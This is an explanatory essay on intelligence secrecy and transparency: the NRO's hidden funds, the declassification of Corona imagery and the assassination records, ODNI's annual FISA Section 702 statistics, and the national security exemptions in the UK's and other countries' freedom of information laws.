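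A joint review by the Defense Department and the CIA found no intent by NRO officials to mislead Congress and judged the construction costs reasonable. Leaders of the House Intelligence Committee also rejected the charge of deception and blamed the senators for not paying attention. But the review found that the building had room for 500 to 1,000 more people than planned, and that it might have been smaller if built openly, because someone independent might have checked how much space the office needed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Get Smarter* called the affair a textbook example of unnecessary secrecy blocking oversight. That seems right, although the evidence points more to officials who were used to nobody checking their work than to a plot. Congress then capped the cost at $310 million and held back $50 million until the review was complete, according to the Congressional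 Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994).

The Senate's questions about the building led to the discovery of a much larger sum. In September 1995, the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund* (1995) reported that the NRO had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent money without telling Congress or its supervisors at the Pentagon and the CIA. The NRO's spokesman declined to comment because the budget was classified. The known total rose to $1.7 billion and then to $3.7 billion.

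The money had piled up because Congress paid for satellites in advance and the work ran late or cost less than expected. Each NRO program office kept its own accounts, and for security reasons the offices were partly secret from one another. Laurie found that even the NRO's top leaders did not know the combined amount, so the secrecy had kept it from people who were cleared to know it.

Representative Norman Dicks told the House in May 1996 that nobody had stolen or lost the NRO's surplus money, and he blamed "lousy bookkeeping". Representative Barney Frank suspected "cleverness", because the NRO and other defense programs got to spend most of the surplus on other things. In the same debate, recorded in the Congressional Record, Frank complained that members could not state the size of the intelligence budget, which the government now publishes. He said they could not even give percentages,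 because listeners would work out the total. Bernie Sanders had already told the House that his proposed 10% cut came to about $3 billion, which implied a total of about $30 billion.

The NRO's director and deputy director had lost their jobs that February, as Lewthwaite reported in *Congress Investigates Secrets Of National Spy Satellite Office*. Congress took back about $2 billion, including $820 million that went to peacekeeping in Bosnia. It also required intelligence agencies to list any construction project costing more than $750,000 separately in their budgets. All of this could have happened while the NRO was secret, but the public would not have heard about it.

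### What the secrecy protected

There is a serious case for keeping the satellites secret. Their orbits are predictable, so a country that knows when one will pass and what its camera can see has time to cover a missile or stop work at a test site. A program may have only a few satellites, each taking years to replace, and an adversary might spoil their advantage with such simple precautions. Laurie also credits secrecy with speeding up the work, because small teams could build what they needed without layers of review.

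In 2000 a commission set up by Congress argued that the NRO had become too open. It wrote that widespread knowledge of the office's existence and public speculation about its satellites had helped terrorists and other adversaries hide. It recommended creating a new, highly secret office for the most advanced systems. Its co-chairman, Senator Bob Kerrey, said, "We've got to get back to black." Six years earlier, Kerrey had praised Clinton for declassifying the NRO's headquarters. The two positions are consistent if secrecy should protect satellite capabilities but not the cost of an office building.

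The commission's claim is hard for outsiders to check because the best examples would be classified. Knowing a camera's abilities would help someone hide from it, but it is much less clear how knowing the NRO's name would. Richard Helms, the CIA director in the early 1970s, worried that one harmless admission would lead to damaging ones. More disclosures did follow the 1992 announcement, but officials still controlled each one.

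Kennedy's fear had also faded long before 1992. The Soviet Union began flying its own spy satellites in 1962, and in 1972 the two countries agreed in arms control treaties not to interfere with each other's means of checking compliance, which included satellites. According to Richelson, some American officials had argued for more openness since the early years of the program because they thought it would make satellite reconnaissance look less like espionage, let more people use the pictures, and protect the credibility of the classification system. After 1973 there was very little reason for the secrecy that had made good sense in 1961, but nobody outside the government could make officials reconsider it.

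### Releasing Corona's photographs

The government took longer to release Corona's photographs than the NRO's name. Corona flew its last mission in 1972, and its cameras were long obsolete by the 1990s. In *CORONA*, a CIA collection of documents about the program, Ruffner (1995) wrote that the end of the Cold War made release possible. Gates had set up a task force to examine the old imagery. It found that releasing the pictures from Corona and two related systems, Argon and Lanyard, would not threaten national security, and recommended releasing all of them.

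Scientists gave the government a positive reason to release the images. A separate group, the Environmental Task Force, had begun studying in 1992 how spy satellite images could help environmental research, and Ruffner credits the group's work, along with congressional interest, with spurring the recommendation. A picture from 1965 can provide an irreplaceable record of where a forest or shoreline used to be. Archaeologists have since used the images to find ancient roads and settlements in the Middle East that farms and reservoirs now cover.

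President Clinton's Executive Order 12951 of February 1995 gave agencies 18 months to declassify the images and send them to the National Archives (White House, *Release of Imagery Acquired by Space-Based National Intelligence Reconnaissance Systems*, 1995). The National Reconnaissance Office's *President Orders Declassification of Historic Satellite Imagery* (1995) lists the total as more than 800,000 images, and the usual count is now more than 860,000. Releasing everything from a few obsolete systems avoided most of the work of reviewing each picture separately.

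The order was much less effective for images that officials had not already agreed to release. It required the intelligence agencies to review pictures from other satellites periodically, with a five-year deadline for certain obsolete film systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Imagery Set to be Disclosed in 2013* (2012) reported that the agencies had effectively ignored this duty, and that Congress had neglected to enforce it, until the director of national intelligence revived the review in May 2010. This slightly overstates the neglect, since the government released pictures from two more camera systems in 2002. But the existence of Hexagon, Corona's main successor, stayed classified until 2011, 25 years after its last launch. Hernandez reported in the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* that officials in 1995 had no plan to release current images automatically after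 a set number of years.

Officials also chose which information about the NRO to release. Corona was a triumph, and Vice President Al Gore announced the release at CIA headquarters. The CIA published documents about the program and held a conference on it in May 1995. In September the public learned from congressional sources, not from the NRO, that the office had more than $1 billion in unspent money. This was far more relevant than Corona to judging how well the government was running the NRO at the time.

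### The assassination records of 2025

President Donald Trump used the same power on January 23, 2025, when he ordered the release of records on the assassinations of President Kennedy, Senator Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. He gave officials 15 days to produce a plan for the John F. Kennedy files and 45 days for the others. The first Kennedy records came out on March 18, less than eight weeks after the order, and the total soon passed 77,000 pages.

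Officials had less discretion over releasing the Kennedy assassination records than over releasing satellite images. In 1992 Congress ordered the government to collect all the assassination records and release them by October 2017, unless the president found that the harm from release outweighed the public interest. Before 2025, the National Archives had made more than 99% of them at least partly available. The 2025 release mostly restored text that earlier releases had blacked out. It revealed more about CIA operations and sources in the 1960s, but did not overturn the official finding that Lee Harvey Oswald killed the president.

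The law alone had not been enough to get all the records released. Trump postponed the release of some in 2017 and 2018, and Joe Biden postponed it again, after agencies warned that disclosure could harm intelligence and foreign relations. In 2025 Trump released records he had earlier withheld, mainly because he now wanted them public, though they were also a little older.

Releasing records quickly also caused harm. Corona's reviewers had months to consider what the pictures would reveal, while the Kennedy release exposed the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, many of them still alive. In July 2025, the government published more than 230,000 pages on King's assassination over the objections of some of his relatives. The FBI's recordings of King remained sealed under a 1977 court order that runs until 2027, which the president could not lift on his own.

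## Statistical transparency reports by US intelligence agencies since 2013

The Corona photographs and the Kennedy files came out decades after the operations they recorded. Since 2014 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, has published yearly figures on ongoing surveillance. Readers learn roughly how many people the agencies target and how often they search for information about Americans, but not who those people are.

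### From Snowden's leaks to a legal duty

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing classified documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The first was a secret court order that required a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records daily. Articles the next day described how the NSA collected messages from American internet companies under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

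Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies and without a separate court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the rules and the categories of intelligence once a year. Agencies could then search the collected messages for those of Americans in contact with the targets.

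The Justice Department already had to report each year how often it had asked the surveillance court for permission to spy. Its letter for 2012 reported 1,856 applications for wiretaps and physical searches. It gave no figure for surveillance under Section 702, where one order can cover everyone the agencies target that year.

Google, Microsoft and other companies also wanted numbers published, to show customers that surveillance orders affected few accounts. They went to the surveillance court, and in January 2014 the government agreed to let them publish totals in broad bands, such as 0 to 999. By then James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had promised annual totals for the whole government. The first report, in June 2014, estimated that the agencies had 89,138 targets under Section 702 in 2013, all covered by a single court order.

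In early 2015, the agencies adopted the Principles of Intelligence Transparency, which commit them to explain their work and its legal limits, and to publish information without waiting for a request, while protecting sources and methods. Nobody outside the government can enforce the principles, but they have had some effect. ODNI cited them when it began publishing how often the FBI searched for information about Americans, a figure the law then allowed the government to omit.

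Congress made most of these disclosures mandatory in June 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act, which also ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The Director of National Intelligence must now publish specified figures every year. The director must also review each surveillance-court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law, and release as much of it as practicable.

### What the April 2026 report counts

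The thirteenth report, ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), covers 2025. In the table below, "Americans" means US persons, the legal term for citizens, permanent residents, and many US companies and associations.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 targets (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Section 702 court orders | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Search terms for Americans: NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
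| NSA searches for Americans in metadata only | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |
| Search terms for Americans: FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Court orders for individual surveillance, based on probable cause | 352 | 342 | 278 |
| Targets of those orders (estimate) | 759 | 602 | 606 |
| National security letters | 11,158 | 10,854 | 8,865 |
| Requests for information in those letters | 32,946 | 37,267 | 29,203 |

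The number of Section 702 targets has nearly quadrupled since 2013, rising every year except 2020. The latest rise was 20% in 2025, which ODNI described as in line with earlier ones. The percentage increases in 2018 and 2019 were larger, but the 58,000 targets added in 2025 were the largest absolute increase. The surveillance court also approved a new category that year, for intelligence on drug trafficking. ODNI does not break the total down by category, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase came from the new one.

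The number of "targets" can differ from the number of people being followed. The NSA counts three targets if it follows three email addresses without knowing that one man uses them all, but only one if it follows a foreign company with 500 employees.

The number of court orders is an even poorer guide to the scale of surveillance. ODNI counts refusals as orders, and one of the three Section 702 orders in 2025 was a refusal. In February the court turned down the first application on drug trafficking, finding that the NSA's and CIA's rules needed to spell out a stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version in April. For individual surveillance, ODNI counts each renewal as a new order, so an initial order and three renewals against one spy count as four orders but one target.

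The search counts are the hardest to compare, and adding the rows together would give a meaningless number. Suppose an NSA analyst looks up one American's email address 20 times. The NSA counts one search term if the analyst searches the content of messages, but 20 searches if the analyst searches only metadata, meaning records of who contacted whom and when. The NSA also counts every term its lawyers have approved for searching content, even if nobody uses it, while the CIA and the FBI count terms their staff used.

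The FBI issues national security letters to demand customer records from phone companies, banks and credit agencies without going to a judge. A letter that covers three email addresses counts as one letter and three requests. The FBI often sends several letters about the same person, so neither figure gives the number of people affected.

In 2025 the surveillance court issued only three orders for business records, with three targets, but these brought in 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, up from 63,260 the year before. Most presumably belong to people who were in contact with a target. The NSA is also naming Americans more often in its intelligence reports. It normally replaces names with a phrase such as "a US person", but in 2025, 2,000 reports that drew on Section 702 named at least one American, up from 1,243 in 2023. Some of the names may have come from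 other surveillance, because the NSA can't easily separate the sources.

### The FBI's changing count

ODNI wrote in the same report that its counting methods do not change, but the FBI's did. The 2015 law had exempted the FBI from counting its searches, and the bureau did not keep separate records of those about Americans. When Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018, it required a record of each search term for an American. The FBI argued that it could log all its searches together, but the surveillance court and its appeals court disagreed.

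The first published count, in April 2022, was up to 3.4 million searches in a single year. More than half of them came from one investigation into foreign hackers' attempts to break into American infrastructure, where the FBI had looked up large numbers of possible victims. The next year it stopped counting repeated uses of the same term:

| Year ending November 30 | Counting every search | Counting each term once |
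|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | not published | 57,094 |
| 2024 | not published | 5,518 |
| 2025 | not published | 7,413 |

Comparing the 3.4 million with the 119,383 would slightly exaggerate the fall. The FBI's method can also overstate the number of Americans, because when agents use a batch tool to search for many terms and only one relates to an American, the bureau counts every search in the batch.

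The published total can also be too low, because it covers only searches made with tools that have been connected to the count. According to the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 that the FBI had a "filtering" tool whose searches for Americans it did not count. The ODNI report published in 2026 still gives a total of 5,518 for that year. The FBI does have a count with published rules, so a member of the House exaggerated in June 2026 by saying that "the FBI has no idea how many U.S. person queries they ran", a remark quoted in California Insider's *Spy Power Set to Lapse Amid Standoff Over Trump’s Intel Pick*.

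In 2024 Congress removed the FBI's exemption and asked for more detail. The new rows are blank for earlier years because nobody had to collect the data. For 2025, they list 786 search terms that the FBI used mainly to protect the American concerned, such as a hacking victim, and 3,934 for people it was investigating. If no term was in both groups, about 2,700 of the year's 7,413 terms were in neither. Part of that gap arises because the FBI started tracking purposes a month after its counting year began.

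A separate row shows the number of searches made only to find evidence of a crime, which rose from 113 to 1,081. All 1,081 were made to find material that the government might have to preserve or hand over in court cases, including evidence that could help a defendant.

### What people did with the figures

Privacy advocates had worried about the FBI's searches for years, but a count in the millions made the searches much easier to argue about. In May 2023 the government also released a court opinion showing that the FBI had misused the database more than 278,000 times, including by searching for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Together, the count and the opinion threatened Section 702's renewal. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for most searches for Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

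The law that did pass, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, required FBI staff to write down a reason for each search for an American and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, but not a warrant. It also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime and required the Justice Department to audit all of the FBI's searches for Americans.

The FBI's count then fell by 90% in a year, a drop that Newsday (2025) covered as national news. Supporters of the program now cite the same series in its defense. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, highlights a 94% fall between 2022 and 2025. The arithmetic is correct, but some of the fall may reflect searches made with tools that weren't counted. Still, it is a good sign that both sides rely on the series, because they can at least argue about the same numbers.

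After the bulk collection of phone records ended, the NSA could still get the records of a target's contacts, and of those contacts' contacts, from phone companies. The transparency reports showed that in 2017 it collected 534 million call records this way for only 40 targets. The NSA ended the program in 2019 and deleted the records, and Congress let the power expire in March 2020.

### Court opinions on a 180-day clock

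The surveillance court's opinions often explain what the statistics leave out, such as which rules an agency broke. The 2015 law set no deadline for reviewing them. The 2024 law gave the government 180 days, and the releases since then suggest that the deadline works:

| Date of opinion | Ruling | Released | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 28, 2025 | Refused an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique | July 11, 2025 | 164 |
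| February 20, 2025 | Refused the first application on drug trafficking | August 19, 2025 | 180 |
| March 18, 2025 | Renewed the existing Section 702 categories | September 12, 2025 | 178 |
| April 9, 2025 | Approved the corrected application on drug trafficking | August 19, 2025 | 132 |

Two of the four opinions came out within two days of the deadline. The March opinion, which ODNI (2025) released with redactions, revealed the FBI's filtering tool. Although these opinions concern current operations, a six-month wait is much shorter than the decade that some appeals to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) have taken. The government has only a few opinions to review each year, and it knows the due date of each when the judge signs it.

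Six months can still be too long to wait for an opinion. On March 17, 2026, while Congress was deciding whether to renew Section 702, the court issued another opinion, which raised concerns about filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies used on Section 702 data (The Washington Times, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden agreed to a 45-day extension of the law after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to press for the opinion's release, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The leaders asked the administration to publish it within 15 days, by May 15.

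The administration did not. Wyden (2026) told other senators in June that the opinion described abuses affecting Americans' rights, but he could give the details only in a classified letter that they had to read in a secure office. The legal deadline for releasing the opinion was September 13, three months after Section 702 expired. A deadline tied to the date of the opinion does not help voters if Congress votes first, so it would be sensible to require release a month before any renewal vote.

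### What the figures cannot show

The report doesn't count targets under Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that governs most American spying abroad. The surveillance court does not approve this spying, and Congress has not required comparable statistics on it. The closest figure is the number of requests by officials to identify Americans whose names are withheld in intelligence reports, which covers information collected under any authority. Agencies received at least 14,174 such requests in 2025 and approved 94% of them, though one agency's numbers were missing.

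No one publishes an estimate of how many Americans have had their communications collected under Section 702. Senator Ron Wyden began asking for one before Snowden's leaks. In 2012 the intelligence agencies' inspector general replied that an estimate was not feasible and that producing it would invade Americans' privacy, and later directors of national intelligence have taken much the same position. The privacy objection has some merit, because an analyst trying to find out whether an unknown email address belongs to an American might have to research a person whom nobody had any reason to investigate.

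The NSA has shown that it can sample the communications it collects. In 2011 it examined 50,440 internet communications by hand, and the surveillance court used the results to estimate that one part of the program was collecting as many as 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. Checking a small sample once and then deleting the notes would intrude far less than thousands of searches a year. The result would be rough, but ODNI's count of targets is also an estimate.

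The statistics also do not show whether the surveillance works. Officials say that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. That is evidence that analysts use it heavily, but it does not establish how often the information changed a decision or whether the agencies could have obtained it another way. Answering those questions requires someone with a security clearance to examine individual cases. When the government's privacy oversight board did this for the later phone records program, it found that the NSA had spent about $100 million and obtained unique information only twice.

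### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress extended it to April 30 and then for 45 days before letting it lapse. All of Title VII, the part of FISA that contains Section 702, ended on June 12, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) noted that this was the first lapse since 2008.

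The surveillance has continued because existing court orders stay in force until they expire on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. In November, some supporters wanted to renew the law before the new Congress began in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Representative Jim Himes, who supports the program and was in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". Wyden opposed any renewal in the old Congress without major reforms.

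The main reporting duties survive because Congress put them outside Title VII of FISA. ODNI must still publish its annual figures, and the 180-day deadline for court opinions still applies. The requirement to count the Americans named in NSA reports was part of Title VII, though that title still governs orders that remain in force.

If Congress does nothing, the Section 702 figures will fall to zero after the orders end, though surveillance would not necessarily decrease. In June two Senate chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order could continue without appearing in the statistics unless officials volunteered the numbers.

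### The intelligence budget total

Getting a single figure for the intelligence budget took much longer. A taxpayer, William Richardson, argued that the Constitution required the government to publish the CIA's spending, but in 1974 the Supreme Court held that he had no right to sue. Officials argued for decades that even the total would help adversaries, who could watch it from year to year for signs of a major new program. They also feared that Congress would then ask for a breakdown.

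Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists sued under FOIA for the 1997 intelligence budget total. CIA director George Tenet released the figure, $26.6 billion, before a judge ruled. It was not far from what Bernie Sanders's remarks in the House had implied the year before. Tenet also released the 1998 figure but refused to release the next one, and in 1999 a judge let him keep it secret despite his two earlier voluntary disclosures.

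The 9/11 Commission recommended publishing the total national intelligence budget, and Congress required it in 2007. The Director of National Intelligence must release the figure within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, unless the president sends Congress a statement that disclosure would damage national security. The first figure released under the law was $43.5 billion for 2007. The figure for 2024 was $76.5 billion, excluding $29.8 billion for military intelligence, which the Pentagon reports separately.

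The government still keeps the budgets of individual agencies secret, despite fears that publishing the total intelligence budget would lead to their disclosure. The fullest breakdown the public has seen came from Snowden. Without a breakdown, the total is of limited use. For example, it would not have revealed the billions of dollars that the National Reconnaissance Office had left unspent.

### Why the reporting has lasted

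The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) dropped its counts of classification decisions after 2017, but ODNI's reports have continued under presidents of both parties. The biggest difference is that Congress specified in law each figure ODNI must report. A director who finds a number awkward or unreliable can explain it but cannot lawfully omit it.

Section 702's expiry dates have helped too. Whenever the law came up for renewal, the agencies had a reason to show restraint and Congress could demand more information in return. Congress added reporting rules in 2018 and 2024. It would lose most of this leverage if it made Section 702 permanent.

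Others also count some of the same things. The federal courts publish their own report on surveillance orders, companies publish their bands, and the surveillance court requires the FBI to report regularly on some of its searches. An agency that published a false number would therefore risk being contradicted by someone outside it. A classified AI program would lack this safeguard unless Congress created it. The published counting rules also let readers notice changes of method like the FBI's. The totals reveal little to the people under surveillance, since a foreign official who reads that the United States has 349,823 targets is no closer to knowing whether he is one of them.

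The series of reports is still fragile. The law doesn't fine agencies for publishing late or incomplete figures. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had to declassify the numbers before the 2026 report came out, according to ODNI (2026). In June President Trump told Bill Pulte, his choice for acting director, to start shrinking the office that compiles them, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). Congress could protect the count by having an inspector general check it every year and by requiring the agencies to list every tool that can search the data, so that the next filtering tool is counted.

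## Security exemptions in the freedom of information laws of the United Kingdom and other countries

The American intelligence agencies whose surveillance appears in ODNI's yearly figures must answer FOIA requests, even if only to refuse them, but British intelligence agencies do not have to. MI5, the domestic security service, can lawfully ignore a request even for harmless information, such as its canteen menu. British law also gives absolute protection to information about the agencies held by other public bodies, which can withhold it without showing that its release would do harm.

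### The double lock

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request information from a public authority, which normally has 20 working days to reply. Anyone who is refused can ask the authority to reconsider and then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a regulator that can order disclosure. Either side can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal and then, on points of law, to the Upper Tribunal. The complaint and the first appeal are free. The Act does not directly cover the intelligence agencies, because Parliament left them off its list of public authorities.

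Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that a listed security body supplied to a public authority, directly or through someone else, and information that "relates to" such a body. The listed bodies include MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6, the eavesdropping agency GCHQ, the special forces and the National Crime Agency. They also include some of the agencies' overseers, such as Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and the judges who approve surveillance warrants. A minister's copy of a letter in which the committee criticises MI5 therefore has the same protection as a report from MI5. In *Corderoy and Ahmed v Information Commissioner, Attorney-General and Cabinet Office* (2017), the Upper Tribunal quoted a lawyer's image of Parliament shutting the front door by leaving the agencies off the Act's list of public authorities, and shutting the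 back door with section 23.

The section 23 exemption is absolute, so officials do not weigh the public interest. According to the ICO's *Section 23*, they also do not have to show harm to the security agencies' work. In *Lownie v The Information Commissioner* (2020), the Upper Tribunal held that an indirect connection to a security body can be enough to make information exempt. But if the Foreign Office obtains an academic thesis for its own purposes and later sends MI6 a copy, the thesis does not become exempt merely because MI6 has read it.

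### Section 24 and ministerial certificates

Section 24 covers other information that could endanger national security. According to the ICO's *Section 24*, the authority must show that secrecy is reasonably necessary, which means more than useful but less than essential. It must then show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

Public bodies can withhold information even when releasing it is unlikely to cause harm. In a case about government orders to airports on searching passengers, the First-tier Tribunal accepted that people should be able to read rules they could be prosecuted for obstructing, but upheld the refusal to release the orders because even a small chance of helping someone attack a plane outweighed this. In January 2026, the ICO's *Atomic Weapons Establishment* (2026) let the body that makes Britain's nuclear warheads withhold even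 the value of its contract with Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

Requesters can still contest the section 24 exemption, and earlier releases can defeat it. In *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor*, a tribunal case about Home Office reports, the regulator conceded that 26 report titles were not exempt because the Home Office had already disclosed them in 2019. It continued to defend withholding the other titles and the reports themselves.

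A minister can support either exemption with a certificate. Under section 23, the certificate is conclusive evidence that the information came from or relates to a security body. Under section 24, it is conclusive evidence that national security requires secrecy, and it can cover information that the authority does not yet hold. The requester or the ICO can appeal to the tribunal, which may quash a section 23 certificate if the information did not come from or relate to a security body. It may quash a section 24 certificate only if the minister lacked reasonable grounds for issuing it. The public interest test still applies to information covered by a section 24 certificate, so the ICO can still order disclosure.

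### Neither confirm nor deny

British authorities can also refuse to say whether they hold information, as American agencies do with a Glomar response. Suppose someone asks the Home Office for its papers on MI5's investigation of Mr X. Saying whether it has any would reveal whether MI5 is investigating him. That information relates to MI5, so section 23 allows the Home Office to refuse to answer, with no public interest test. Section 24 allows the same kind of refusal, but the test applies.

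An authority can use section 23 to refuse to say whether it has information. The ICO tries to confine these refusals to cases where a security body might realistically be involved and the authority might realistically know about it. For example, a parish council cannot use section 23 to avoid saying whether it has information on a plot to assassinate a politician, because nobody would expect it to have any.

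In May 2026 the ICO (2026) overruled the Cabinet Office in a case about the drone incident at Gatwick Airport. The requester had asked whether officials had flagged FOI requests about the incident for the clearing house, which coordinated replies to sensitive requests. The ICO found that national security did not require the Cabinet Office to hide whether it held this information, and that the public interest would have favored an answer anyway.

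An authority will also struggle to retract an admission that it holds information. The tax authority, HMRC, told the tax specialist Thomas Elsbury that it held information about its staff's use of large language models. It later decided that, under an exemption for tax collection, it should have neither confirmed nor denied this, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal ordered HMRC to answer each part of the request or risk contempt proceedings.

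### Hiding which exemption applies

The same information cannot fall under both section 23 and section 24, so citing either one can reveal something sensitive. If the government announces a terrorist suspect's arrest and someone asks how the police caught him, the Home Office would reveal that a security body was involved by citing section 23, or that none was by citing section 24. The ICO's *How sections 23 and 24 interact* therefore lets authorities cite the two "in the alternative", without saying which one they are relying on. The ICO knows which one applies but leaves it out of its published decision, as it did in *Cabinet Office* (2025), a dispute over several named files.

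In November 2020 a First-tier Tribunal panel ruled this practice unlawful because the Act requires authorities to specify the exemption they rely on. 5 Essex Chambers' *Sections 23 and 24 of FOIA* (2021) called the ruling a minor shock to the security world. The Upper Tribunal reversed it in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office v Information Commissioner, Williams and Others* (2021). According to *FOIA and security bodies*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, the judges interpreted the duty to specify in light of the exemptions' purpose.

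Masking, like a Glomar response, prevents these telltale patterns, but requesters have to argue about the public interest without knowing whether the argument can affect the outcome. The historian Andrew Lownie was one of the requesters who lost in 2021. He lost again in January 2026, when the First-tier Tribunal held in *Lownie v Information Commissioner* (2026) that the information he wanted was exempt under one section or the other. The tribunal gave the rest of its reasons only to the government and the regulator.

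### Legal advice on a drone strike

On August 21, 2015, a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff, near Raqqa in Syria. Two other men died with him, one of them also British. The House of Commons had not authorised airstrikes in Syria. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that the attorney general had found a clear legal basis for the strike. The journalist Jenna Corderoy and Yasmine Ahmed of Rights Watch (UK), a campaign group, asked for the legal advice.

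The government claimed that all of the legal advice on the strike related to security bodies, because the agencies had supplied the intelligence and their staff needed to know what the law allowed. The Upper Tribunal agreed that, in ordinary English, the advice related to them. But it found that officials could separate the general legal reasoning from the facts of the strike and write it out like a textbook chapter. It held that Parliament had not meant section 23 to cover this reasoning, because the public and Parliament had the same interest as the agencies in whether government policy was lawful.

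The requesters still lost. The general reasoning fell under two qualified exemptions, for advice from the government's law officers and for legal privilege. The tribunal acknowledged that publishing the advice would stimulate debate, but thought a proper debate was possible without it, as a parliamentary committee's report had shown. It also gave weight to the need for frank legal advice and the risk of lawsuits.

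The argument from the committee's report is weak because the committee had complained that ministers left important questions unanswered, including whether human rights law applied to such strikes. Outsiders could debate the law but could not tell whether the government's lawyers had considered the main objections. In the United States, the Second Circuit had ordered the release of similar advice in 2014, partly because officials had relied on it in public. The British judges held that Cameron had only stated the government's position and had not waived confidentiality.

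*Corderoy* made the regulator's checks stricter. The information commissioner had ruled for the government without reading the advice, relying on a senior official's assurance. The tribunal found that this unfairly let the government decide its own case. The commissioner should have treated it as a warning that the attorney general's office and the Cabinet Office had at first disagreed about whether section 23 applied. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) now expects authorities to consider separating out material with only a remote link to the agencies. It may still accept a written explanation from a senior official who has read the material, if it seems plausible that section 23 covers everything.

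### Old records

The Public Records Act 1958 requires departments to transfer records worth keeping to The National Archives by the time they are 20 years old (previously 30). Once a record of that age is there, section 23 becomes a qualified exemption, so officials must weigh the public interest. The Upper Tribunal held in the 2020 *Lownie* case that the agencies' need for secrecy still carries great weight.

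However, departments can keep records for longer with a minister's permission, and a standing instrument, renewed in 2021, gives that permission for security and intelligence records. The exemption weakens only for records in the official archives, so it remains absolute for a 40-year-old file that a department has kept. The National Archives cited section 23 in its reply to a request about this arrangement. Under the British rule, unlike the American 25-year rule, a record's age affects the exemption only after the government has decided to transfer the record to the archives.

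### What the outcome figures show

The British government publishes outcomes for all requests, but its bulletins give no totals for sections 23 and 24. In 2024 central government bodies fully granted 29% of the requests they could have decided, the lowest share since monitoring began in 2005, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2025). The low share is probably largely due to a surge in requests for old military service records, since a quarter of the total were still waiting for an answer. Officials fully granted 39% of the requests they had decided. That share was 41% in the first three months of 2026, based on the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026).

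Requesters won at least partly in 156 (24%) of the 646 complaints to the ICO from 2023 with known outcomes. But these complaints cover every subject, and personal data is by far the most common reason for withholding information, so the figure is a poor guide to the odds of obtaining information withheld on security grounds.

### Australia, India, Canada and New Zealand

| Country | Does the law cover intelligence agencies? | Protection for their information in other hands |
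|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No | Absolute exemption for anything from or about them |
| Australia | No | Documents from them are outside the law, wherever they are |
| India | Only for allegations of corruption or human rights violations | Outside the law, with the same exceptions |
| Canada | Yes | Officials must reasonably expect injury |
| New Zealand | Yes | Officials must show likely prejudice to security |

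Australia's Freedom of Information Act 1982 lists agencies that are exempt from it, including the domestic security service, ASIO, and the inspector-general who oversees the intelligence agencies. Documents from these agencies, and extracts or summaries of them, remain exempt when a department holds them. Apart from any such extracts or summaries, a memo that the department's own staff write about ASIO is exempt only if it meets an ordinary test, such as damage to security. The Australian rule is therefore narrower than the British exemption for information that "relates to" a security body. Once ASIO's records are 20 years old, people can request them under a separate archives law and appeal against a refusal.

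India's Right to Information Act 2005 also has a list of excluded organisations, but section 24 makes an exception for information about allegations of corruption and human rights violations. In human rights cases, the Central Information Commission must approve the release, and the organisation has 45 days to provide the information. In 2024 the Delhi High Court held that the Central Bureau of Investigation could not use its place on the list to refuse records about alleged corruption in a hospital's purchases. The exception helps most when someone already suspects wrongdoing. The government can add organisations to the list without a new law, and in 2023 it added CERT-In, the national agency for responding to cyberattacks.

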